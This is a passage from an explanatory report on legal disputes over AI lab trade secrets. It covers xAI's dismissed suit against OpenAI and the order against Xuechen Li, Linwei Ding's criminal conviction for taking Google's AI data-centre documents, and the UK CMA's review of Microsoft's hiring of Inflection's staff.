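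Most of the complaint concerned two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. xAI alleged that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that Fraiture copied source code to a personal device, along with a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans. Both men had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time of the copying. In the ruling, Lin connected the recruiter with only these two of the eight.

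According to xAI, OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with an interview presentation that Li gave on 13 July, kept him waiting for more than a week, and offered him a job only after he had taken the code. It says the recruiter had also sent Li a link that xAI believed led to a cloud storage site, and that he uploaded the code the next day.

OpenAI answered these claims in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025). It said the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and pointed out that even xAI alleged that Li had uploaded the code to his own account, not to OpenAI's. It denied that the presentation had taken place. xAI itself believed that Fraiture had deleted the code while on paid garden leave from xAI, before he started at OpenAI on 2 September. OpenAI described the suit as an attempt to intimidate xAI's remaining staff.

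The two companies also disagreed about a senior finance executive who had moved to a job involving OpenAI's data centres. xAI said he had called its data centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI replied that he was referring to xAI's data centre team. The distinction matters in law because a plan for powering and cooling a data centre can be a trade secret, but the people who know how to build one quickly may work for whoever they like.

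### The order against Xuechen Li

xAI had sued Li himself about four weeks before it sued OpenAI. He had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and he helped to train Grok. xAI says that he admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives this sequence:

- **25 July 2025:** Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. The same day he copied files from his work laptop to personal storage, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his system logs.
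- **28 July:** He resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.
- **1 August:** On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned everything.
- **11 August:** xAI found the copying in a routine review of its security logs and demanded the files back.
- **18 August:** He agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts, but did not give them the password to the account that mattered most. He had changed it a week earlier, and his lawyer said he didn't remember it.
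- **28 August:** xAI sued.

On 2 September Lin issued a temporary restraining order, which holds until a court can consider the matter properly. It barred Li from any role at OpenAI connected with generative AI and from communicating with the company about AI technology, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025).

xAI got this order 39 days after the copying. Waymo waited 17 months for its injunction, mostly because Google took about ten months to notice the downloads, against xAI's 17 days. Even so, Li had been gone for ten days by the time xAI looked. If it had checked his logs on the day he resigned, it would have found the copying while he still worked there and before he signed anything.

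The order against Li went further than the one against Levandowski, who could still work on other parts of Uber's car. Generative AI is nearly all of OpenAI's business, so Li had little left to do there. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court put conditions on a job but not forbid it, and Li's case suggests that a judge will accept conditions that come close to a ban when the evidence of copying is strong. The case is weak evidence of this, though, because his lawyer conceded at the hearing that there would be an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). A researcher who had taken no files would have had much stronger arguments against one.

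Li never started at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, whose posts on the litigation include *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, describes the withdrawal as a consequence of the order. But the firm also reports OpenAI's account that it withdrew the offer shortly after Li accepted, which he had done by 1 August. OpenAI may therefore have withdrawn the offer before any judge was involved.

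Either way, xAI's later case was weaker because Li did not work at OpenAI. To hold OpenAI responsible for something he did with the code, xAI had to show that he had used it in his job there. Beck Reed Riden treats this as a warning to employers that an early win against an individual can undermine a claim against the company that hired him.

The warning seems slightly overstated. Fraiture did start at OpenAI, and the claim about him failed too, because xAI couldn't show that he had used anything. Letting Li start would have helped xAI only if he had then used the code and xAI had found out, which xAI had little reason to want. By stopping him, xAI gave up a doubtful claim for damages but probably kept its source code away from OpenAI. A government that held a special share in xAI would have gladly accepted that exchange.

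The order could not guarantee that Li had handed over every copy. According to his own filings, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him and told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Like Levandowski, he relied on his right not to incriminate himself, and he declined to answer many of xAI's questions about where the files were. Lin ruled that he had to appear for questioning and invoke that right separately for each question he refused to answer.

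### Possession by a new hire

When a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed at the outset, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly show a breach of the law. Lin ruled on 24 February 2026 that the facts xAI alleged did not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She thought xAI might have good claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

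A company that gets someone else to misappropriate a secret is also liable, but Lin found no facts to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged the copying. xAI had the Signal messages, the link, and the recruiter's reply of "nw!" (presumably "no worries") to a message, its contents unknown, that Li sent around the time of one download. One would expect this timing if OpenAI had asked for the code, but also if two engineers who were changing jobs had each decided to keep some of their work.

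An employer can also be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, including things it has forbidden. So if a new hire at OpenAI had used a stolen file to improve a model, OpenAI could have been liable even if no manager knew. But the use has to happen after the person starts work, and at least partly for the employer's benefit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) set out Lin's provisional views on each of the eight people, and her February ruling came to the same result.

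| Person | What xAI alleged | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Copied the source code | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Fraiture | Copied source code and a video about a month before he started | Nothing suggested that he used them at OpenAI |
| Finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to certify that he had kept nothing | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
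| Two employees | Kept work chats and shared information with an unnamed third party | Nothing showed that the information was a trade secret or that they shared it for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document after he had left | He failed |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI alleged nothing specific that they had done |

Fraiture's case matters most for other labs. xAI alleged that he took source code the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer and then started a similar job there. Lin wrote that if this were enough, a company would risk a lawsuit whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files when leaving their previous employer. She called that "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

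The reasoning fits California's rejection of inevitable disclosure. Courts there won't assume that a departing employee will use the secrets she remembers, so it would be odd for them to assume that her new employer has used the secrets stored on her laptop. The old employer can still sue the person who has the files, as xAI did.

However, the rule protects a lab that deliberately avoids finding out what its new researcher has kept just as much as one that honestly doesn't know.

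xAI's lawyers argued at the hearing that they couldn't have evidence of what OpenAI told the engineers until discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant records. Lin was not persuaded. In March she also refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more evidence, because xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Her position is the normal one, and it spares companies from having rivals search their records on a hunch. But it means that a lab needs some luck to get anywhere. Waymo had it when a supplier sent it a drawing of Uber's circuit board by mistake.

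### Asking a candidate about past work

xAI tried again in March with a new version of its complaint, built around Li's interview. It now alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. Li had done both for Grok 4. OpenAI usually asks engineers to present a past project, and it had arranged for Li to meet the leaders of its own teams in those areas. xAI argued that to ask him for such a presentation was as good as asking for its methods.

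Lin rejected this on 15 June 2026 in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). Interviewers routinely ask candidates what they have worked on, and if that counted as inducing them to reveal secrets, almost every employer would be at risk. An engineer can describe the technical side of a project without revealing its secrets. xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI asked for more than such a description.

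xAI also had Li's slides, or at least a description of them. They covered xAI's training recipes, which ones had worked best and what had gone wrong, and the first page bore the words "confidential material". An xAI engineer confirmed that they contained several trade secrets. xAI argued that OpenAI's specialists must have realised this as they listened, and that an honest company would have stopped considering him.

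The slides did not persuade Lin that the interviewers knew or should have known. xAI hadn't filed them with the court, so she couldn't tell how detailed they were. It also hadn't alleged that Li showed them on a screen, so he might have used them as notes and never read the label aloud. Anyone who saw the label might have thought it referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. A company can also regard information as confidential when it isn't a trade secret.

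She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant had allegedly received a report with Genentech's name on it, marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only", and been told not to show it to others. This suggests that a lab should put its name on every page it wants to keep secret, although that won't help with what a candidate says from memory.

Lin added that even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, it would only have received them, and that courts read the federal act as requiring some active effort to acquire a secret. xAI relied on a 2010 appeal ruling, *JustMed v. Byce*, which used a dictionary definition of "acquire" as coming into possession of something. Lin answered that the ruling dealt with Idaho law and did not consider the difference between actively acquiring something and passively receiving it.

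This part of her reasoning seems easier to challenge than the rest. A company that invites an engineer to present his work and sends its own specialists in the same field to listen is not especially passive. Lin would presumably reply that OpenAI asked to hear about a project, not secrets. If she is right, a lab that hears a rival's secrets in an interview does not violate the act until it uses or discloses them.

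Job interviews may therefore be a larger gap in a lab's defences than the law's focus on job changes suggests. When a leading AI lab interviews a researcher from a rival, the interviewer is an expert who can ask questions, as in the visits through which laboratories learned to build TEA lasers. An interviewer who hears which approaches a candidate is proud of, and which he doesn't bother to mention, learns something about the other lab's results even if she never makes him an offer.

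Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint a second time. In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). It filed its opening brief in August, arguing that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and supplied "a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability" (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret* (2026)).

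On the day of xAI's notice, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that xAI had sued to discourage its employees from joining OpenAI, not to protect real secrets. The federal act allows such an award for a claim made in bad faith, but Beck Reed Riden notes that awards are rare because most courts require proof both that the claim was baseless and that the motive was improper. A finding of bad faith would matter more than the money, which is trivial for either company, because it would make other labs hesitate to sue over departures they merely found suspicious.

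### Proving that a model used a secret

The case ended early, before anyone had to determine whether any of xAI's methods were in OpenAI's models. Working that out might have been harder than anything xAI did have to prove.

Use of a secret often leaves signs that an outsider can see. If a salesman takes a customer list, his new employer starts calling the customers. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk alleged that a competitor's design software had the same peculiar bugs as its own, an overlap that is hard to explain except by copying.

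A language model contains much less evidence of what an engineer brought from her old lab. Suppose she remembers that the lab doubled the share of mathematics in its training data halfway through a run, and her new lab does the same at her suggestion. The resulting model is a file of perhaps several hundred billion numbers. Nearly all of them are slightly different from what they would have been, so nobody can pick out the ones that came from her suggestion. The model may be better at mathematics, but it might have improved for many other reasons.

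Beck Reed Riden says this is because even the developers of these models don't fully understand how the models work, and cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in support. That is only part of the difficulty, because a complete explanation of every number in the model would show how it does mathematics, but not who proposed the data mixture or where she learned it.

Any evidence is in the new lab's records. An expert who can compare the two labs' source code has a good chance of spotting copied passages. If an engineer is suspected of bringing an idea in her memory, it helps to know when the new lab first tried it. If the first experiment took place a week after she arrived, and no earlier message mentions the idea, a court might conclude that she brought it from her old lab. The logs of AI agents add to these records, because an engineer who asks an agent to try a particular fix creates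 a dated record that she proposed it.

None of this helps an employer whose case ends before it can see the records. Such an employer needs a sign of use visible from outside, and one federal court in California has accepted speed as such a sign.

In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide had no access to AllRide's code to compare with its own, so its expert examined what AllRide's cars could do in a public demonstration ten weeks after one of the men had left WeRide. He considered it impossible to develop those abilities independently in that time. The court accepted this as evidence of misappropriation and granted a preliminary injunction.

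AllRide's cars provided some further evidence. AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, whereas most competitors put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. WeRide's expert said the stolen code would have been useful only with the radar where WeRide put it.

The argument from speed works only if the competitor started with almost nothing and the minimum time for the work is fairly well known. AllRide was a new company, but OpenAI had been training large models for years before xAI existed, and would say that it had worked on any given method long before Li applied for a job. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model so quickly that producing a result in ten weeks would be very weak evidence. AI agents also speed up research, which makes it even harder to say that a result came too soon.

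Suppose a lab spent eight months on a method, and a rival announces the same result six weeks after hiring one of the researchers responsible. The rival can answer that it had the idea last year and only recently got enough chips to test it, or that a general hint about what works had been circulating in San Francisco since the spring. Either could easily be true, and an honest expert would have trouble ruling out independent development.

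WeRide's argument could work better against a newcomer. If a company that had never trained a large model hired one engineer from a leading lab and matched that lab's results ten weeks later, its speed would need an explanation. It might still have started from an open-weight model or trained on the leading model's answers, and a court would have to rule those out first. A shared oddity like the position of the radar would be better evidence. If two labs process their data with the same harmless mistake, they probably didn't make it independently, although an outsider could rarely see it. Beck Reed Riden also suggests watching a rival's patents, but frontier labs tend to keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them.

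### Apple's suit over hardware

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued in November. The claims on both sides are allegations. Apple's claims differ from xAI's in ways that could matter in court. They concern hardware designs as well as files, and Apple accuses OpenAI itself of misconduct, whereas xAI could describe little more than what its former employees had done.

Lin found that xAI's complaint lacked facts about OpenAI's own conduct. If a plaintiff can give specific facts about what a rival's managers asked for or knowingly accepted, it doesn't have to prove that a new hire later used a stolen file in her job. xAI did allege that OpenAI had directed the theft, but Lin gave that allegation no weight without specific facts to support it.

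It is also easier to prove that a trade secret was used when the product is hardware. Anyone can buy a finished device, take it apart and measure it, and outside suppliers handle the drawings before it goes on sale. A component that copies an unusual design choice can be evidence of use, much like the radar on AllRide's roof.

Proving that OpenAI used Apple's secrets would still not be easy. Waymo's case against Uber was also about hardware, and it settled without a finding that Uber had used any particular secret. Even if Apple won on hardware, the victory would do little for an AI lab that suspects a competitor of using its training recipe, because the lab can't buy and take apart a training run as Apple could a device.

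## United States v. Linwei Ding: the criminal case over Google's AI secrets

xAI's suit against OpenAI failed mainly because xAI couldn't show that anyone there had used its code. A prosecutor doesn't need to show that. Under US federal law, an engineer who copies a trade secret to profit from it at the owner's expense has committed a crime even if he never uses it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. The jury also found him guilty of economic espionage for the benefit of China's government, but the judge threw out that part of the verdict in August.

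### A second job in China

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential documents on 21 May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection by Google, which monitored some transfers out of its network.

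About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding went to China that October, stayed for five months, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large numbers of AI chips. He was still working for Google and did not tell it about either company, although his contract barred outside work related to its business.

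On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Five days later he sent colleagues a document stating that they had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first caught Ding on 2 December, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the Google information he had. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. After signing the statement, and less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

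Google learned about the Beijing presentation around 29 December. It then searched Ding's past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office in early December, while Ding was in China. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and the authorities arrested him that March.

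### 105 documents out of 1,255

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys graphics processors (GPUs) from another company. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the TPUs and their machines and software, two concerned Google's GPU machines and software, and two concerned a network card Google designed to move data quickly. All seven described the equipment Google uses to train its models, and none covered model weights or training recipes.

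Published accounts of how much Ding took vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gives the lowest count of files, and Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the fullest figures.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files alleged in the first indictment, March 2024 |
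| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files alleged in the second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors eventually said he had transferred |
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | Material containing trade secrets, so probably the length of the 105 documents |

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives the number of files as 14,000, but that is almost certainly the number of pages. Accounts also differ on the end date. The theft charges stop at 17 April 2023, but Ding continued to upload confidential files until 2 May.

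The charges therefore covered only about one in twelve of the documents Ding took. Prosecutors have to prove that particular documents contain trade secrets, even though a company may treat nearly everything its engineers write as confidential.

### Theft and espionage

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A person commits theft of trade secrets by taking, copying or keeping a secret without permission, intending that someone other than the owner (possibly the thief) will benefit economically and knowing that this will harm the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count.

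Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires the person to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. A private company in Shanghai doesn't qualify just because it is Chinese. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, compared with up to $250,000 for trade secret theft.

Prosecutors charged Ding with both offences for each of the seven categories, 14 counts in all. In 2025 he asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria ruled that the act requires neither, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025) reported. He also read "benefit" to include a strategic or reputational advantage.

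Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial largely because a Zhisuan memo described efforts to sell its services to public universities and city governments. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government and not just himself. At a hearing that April he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

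### The argument that Ding was only a bad employee

Ding's lawyers told the jury that Google and the prosecutors were turning the company's staff rules into criminal laws. One of them said that a person can be a bad employee without being a criminal.

Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the 105 documents weren't trade secrets. They said Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that one item it had labelled confidential was a picture of a cartoon. They also argued that the documents had little value by themselves, because Google's advantage came from the billions of dollars it had spent on its data centres.

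The most serious objection was that Google had not taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret. The defence said in its closing argument that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The indictment described access as limited to employees whose work related to the subject. Google did have passwords, logs, confidentiality agreements and staff training, and the law doesn't require perfect security.

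Ding's behaviour probably damaged his defence more than the technical evidence did. If he thought the documents were public or worthless, he had little reason to hide his actions or sign a false statement about them. Prosecutors also told the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. The jury had to mark which documents it considered trade secrets, and it convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That is less than two minutes per document, although the jurors had already heard more than two weeks of evidence and argument.

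The defence still had a point that applies beyond this case, since many engineers break some workplace rule about documents and it would be alarming if each of them risked prison. The act partly protects them by requiring proof of intent. A researcher who forgets to delete some old slides has broken her contract, but she hasn't committed theft of trade secrets unless she intends someone other than her employer to profit from them. Ding, by contrast, had founded a company in the same field and told its staff that they would copy Google's platform.

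### Intent at the time of the copying

Most of the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese government dated from the autumn of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that cited national policies on AI. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

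The thefts in the indictment had ended that April. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned from the beginning to make his company succeed by working with the state.

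Prosecutors also argued that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime, which would mean that Ding was seeking government customers while still committing it. Chhabria disagreed, saying that Ding had already stolen the files and was only moving them. He added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft. Ding's lawyer said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

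On 29 June Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding had later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

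Under the ruling, prosecutors can still bring the espionage charge against someone who makes a deal with a state body and then copies the files. They may also be able to avoid the timing problem by drafting their charges differently, because the act covers possession of secrets that a person knows to be stolen. Ding still had the files in December 2023, but the indictment gave dates before 18 April for every count. A court might object, however, that keeping stolen files is not a new crime for the person who stole them.

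### A year less a day

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000.

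The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show he had intended to cause it financial harm. They relied on Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

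Federal sentencing guidelines base the punishment for theft largely on the loss the thief caused or intended. If an employer catches someone before he has used the files, there may be no actual loss, and the loss he intended is hard to estimate. A thief caught early may therefore receive a shorter sentence.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). To win, the department has to persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent. A win would restore the jury's verdict on those counts, and Ding could then face a longer sentence.

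### Whether prosecution deters

After the verdict, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said it showed that "the theft of this valuable technology will not go unpunished". A prosecution can frighten an engineer in a way that a civil suit may not, because a new employer can't settle criminal charges with shares or serve the engineer's prison sentence. Ding's sentence was short, but he had already spent two and a half years as a defendant, and other AI companies are unlikely to want to hire him.

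Ding began copying Google's files less than two years after a court sentenced Anthony Levandowski, the engineer in the Waymo case, to prison. Perhaps Levandowski's pardon weakened the deterrent, or perhaps Ding didn't expect to be caught. He had some reason not to, since Google found the evidence of his uploads in its logs only after he had publicly pitched his start-up. An engineer who avoided such publicity might have left with the files and never faced a charge.

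The threat of prison is also much weaker for someone who has left the country. Ding was in China in early December 2023 but came back to California. If he had stayed in China, American prosecutors could have charged him but would probably never have tried him.

Sanctions can reach people and companies that a criminal court can't. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up incubator) and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports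 that the first sanctions under that law, in February 2026, targeted a Russian broker and two companies.

The State Department could impose sanctions without convincing a jury, and it did so two months after Chhabria had rejected the espionage charges. The sanctions probably matter little to Zhisuan, which never made much progress. They matter more to MiraclePlus, which invests in many Chinese start-ups, and they give other investors a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and promised "necessary measures".

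Prosecutions may also harm the labs if researchers who have done nothing wrong come to feel like suspects, because some of them may leave and take their skill with them. Chhabria doubted whether prosecutors would have pursued the same conduct for another country, and Chinese researchers in the United States may share that doubt. Law360 reported that in June 2026 Chhabria rejected a claim by Ding's lawyers that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

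### What the case protected

The files were in Ding's personal account for up to 19 months before Google discovered the main set of uploads, and he could have shared them with anyone during that time. His lawyers said he never transferred or sold them. If so, Google's secrets stayed out of competitors' hands mainly because Ding chose not to share them or failed to, rather than because the law stopped him.

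FBI agents searched Ding's home eight days after Google found the uploads. Google would have struggled to get a court order to seize his devices that quickly. The search may have done more to contain the files than anything that followed. The verdict came 25 months after Google's discovery, and by then a competent competitor could have made full use of the files.

Google might have prevented much of the theft by letting Ding see only its GPU documents, although he might then have done his job less well. His job was to make GPUs run efficiently, but Google had authorised him to see information about its data centres generally. Five of the seven categories of secrets concerned its TPUs or its network card.

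Suppose instead that Ding had resigned in June 2022 and gone to work for Rongshu with only what he remembered. California law would have voided any non-compete agreement, and joining a competitor isn't a crime. He could truthfully have told investors that he had worked on Google's platform and knew how to build something similar, though US export controls might have limited the technical details he could pass on.

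The Economic Espionage Act forbids communicating a trade secret without permission, which could include a memorised one. But if Ding had relied only on memory, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he said in a meeting in Beijing, probably without anyone from the meeting willing to testify. In the actual case, they had more than a thousand files and records of when he uploaded them.

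A prosecutor told the jury that Ding stole because he wanted more than "his knowledge and experience could get him". Even with the files, he doesn't seem to have got far, much like the physicists who had written instructions for a laser but couldn't make it work. But his company, Zhisuan, had less than a year before the FBI search, so his failure is only weak evidence that the documents were useless without a skilled team. The researchers whom rival labs compete to hire have much more knowledge and experience to offer than Ding had, and less need to copy anything. If one of them leaves without taking files, prosecutors will have very little to charge her with.

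## Microsoft and Inflection: when hiring a team counts as buying a business

When most of a lab's researchers leave together for the same employer, competition law may apply even if none of them takes a file, because the new employer may have acquired a business without buying a company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took this view in 2024 of Microsoft, which had hired nearly all the staff of the AI start-up Inflection.

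In a team hire like this one, a company hires most of another company's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company itself. American lawyers usually call this a reverse acquihire. The staff resign, but as in a sale, the company they leave also signs agreements with their new employer.

### The deal of March 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It trained its own models and offered Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. Less than a year before the deal, it raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general.

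On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI work and Simonyan as his chief scientist. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes what Microsoft had agreed:

- **Job offers:** Microsoft made offers to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted.
- **Licence:** Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood that day. Inflection still owned everything and could license it to others.
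- **Waiver:** For a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the recruitment of the staff.
- **Credit:** Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- **Transition services:** Some of the people Microsoft had hired would give Inflection technical support for a while.

Microsoft bought no shares in this deal, though it had invested in Inflection earlier. The CMA kept the prices out of its published decision, but NAAG gives the value of the licensing arrangement as $650 million.

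The transition services are a good indication of how much know-how had moved. Inflection still had its code and models, but its new staff needed help from the people who had just left.

Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want to buy all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't need Inflection's chatbot or its users. It said it had bought the licence so that its new staff could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. OpenAI had neither a licence nor a waiver when it hired engineers from xAI, and xAI sued.

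### The enterprise test

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". A buyer can therefore acquire an enterprise even if the company that used to run it keeps its name, its owners and its patents.

If Microsoft had rented some servers and hired 70 engineers from 70 different companies, it would have had what it needed to start a business, but it would not have acquired one. The CMA calls resources acquired this way "bare assets". The Supreme Court drew the distinction between bare assets and a business in 2015, in a case about the cross-Channel ferry company SeaFrance. To apply it, the CMA asks whether the buyer got more than it could have got by acquiring the same things separately on the open market and, if so, whether the extra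 value exists because those things had already been working together in the old business. It looks for economic continuity, meaning that the buyer can carry on at least part of what the old business was doing.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only factors of production. It said each employee had decided individually to resign and accept an offer. No offer depended on anyone else accepting, there was no minimum number of acceptances, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It also said that hiring from other companies is normal in a competitive labour market. Inflection still ran Pi and was free to use its technology as it chose, so Microsoft did not control its commercial future.

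The CMA replied that how the staff had legally moved mattered less than the fact that the core of the team now worked at Microsoft. AI products go out of date quickly unless someone keeps developing them, so the CMA considered the development team to be the core of any business that builds models or chatbots. Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start on its products immediately. The CMA was also satisfied, from both companies' internal documents, that the team had continued Inflection's consumer AI plans at Microsoft.

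The waiver weakened Microsoft's argument about individual choices, because Microsoft had made it a condition of sending any job offers. Each employee could refuse, but none would have received an offer under this plan if Inflection and its shareholders had not first agreed to the recruitment.

It is less clear how the CMA would treat a team hire with no licence. In its summary, the CMA wrote that acquiring a team with relevant know-how "may" be enough even without other assets, but in a later passage it wrote that the team and its know-how would have been sufficient in this case. Since Microsoft also took a licence to all the relevant technology, the CMA did not have to rely on the team alone. Microsoft had little reason to challenge the finding in court because the CMA had cleared the deal.

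The CMA also needed a second basis for jurisdiction. Inflection's UK turnover was too small to qualify, so the CMA used the companies' combined share of UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024. This was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5%. Most of the rest was ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The CMA could not have used this test if a company with no chatbot in the UK had hired the same team, even though just as much know-how would have moved.

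### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA decided that it could review the deal, but cleared it on 4 September 2024 after finding no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition.

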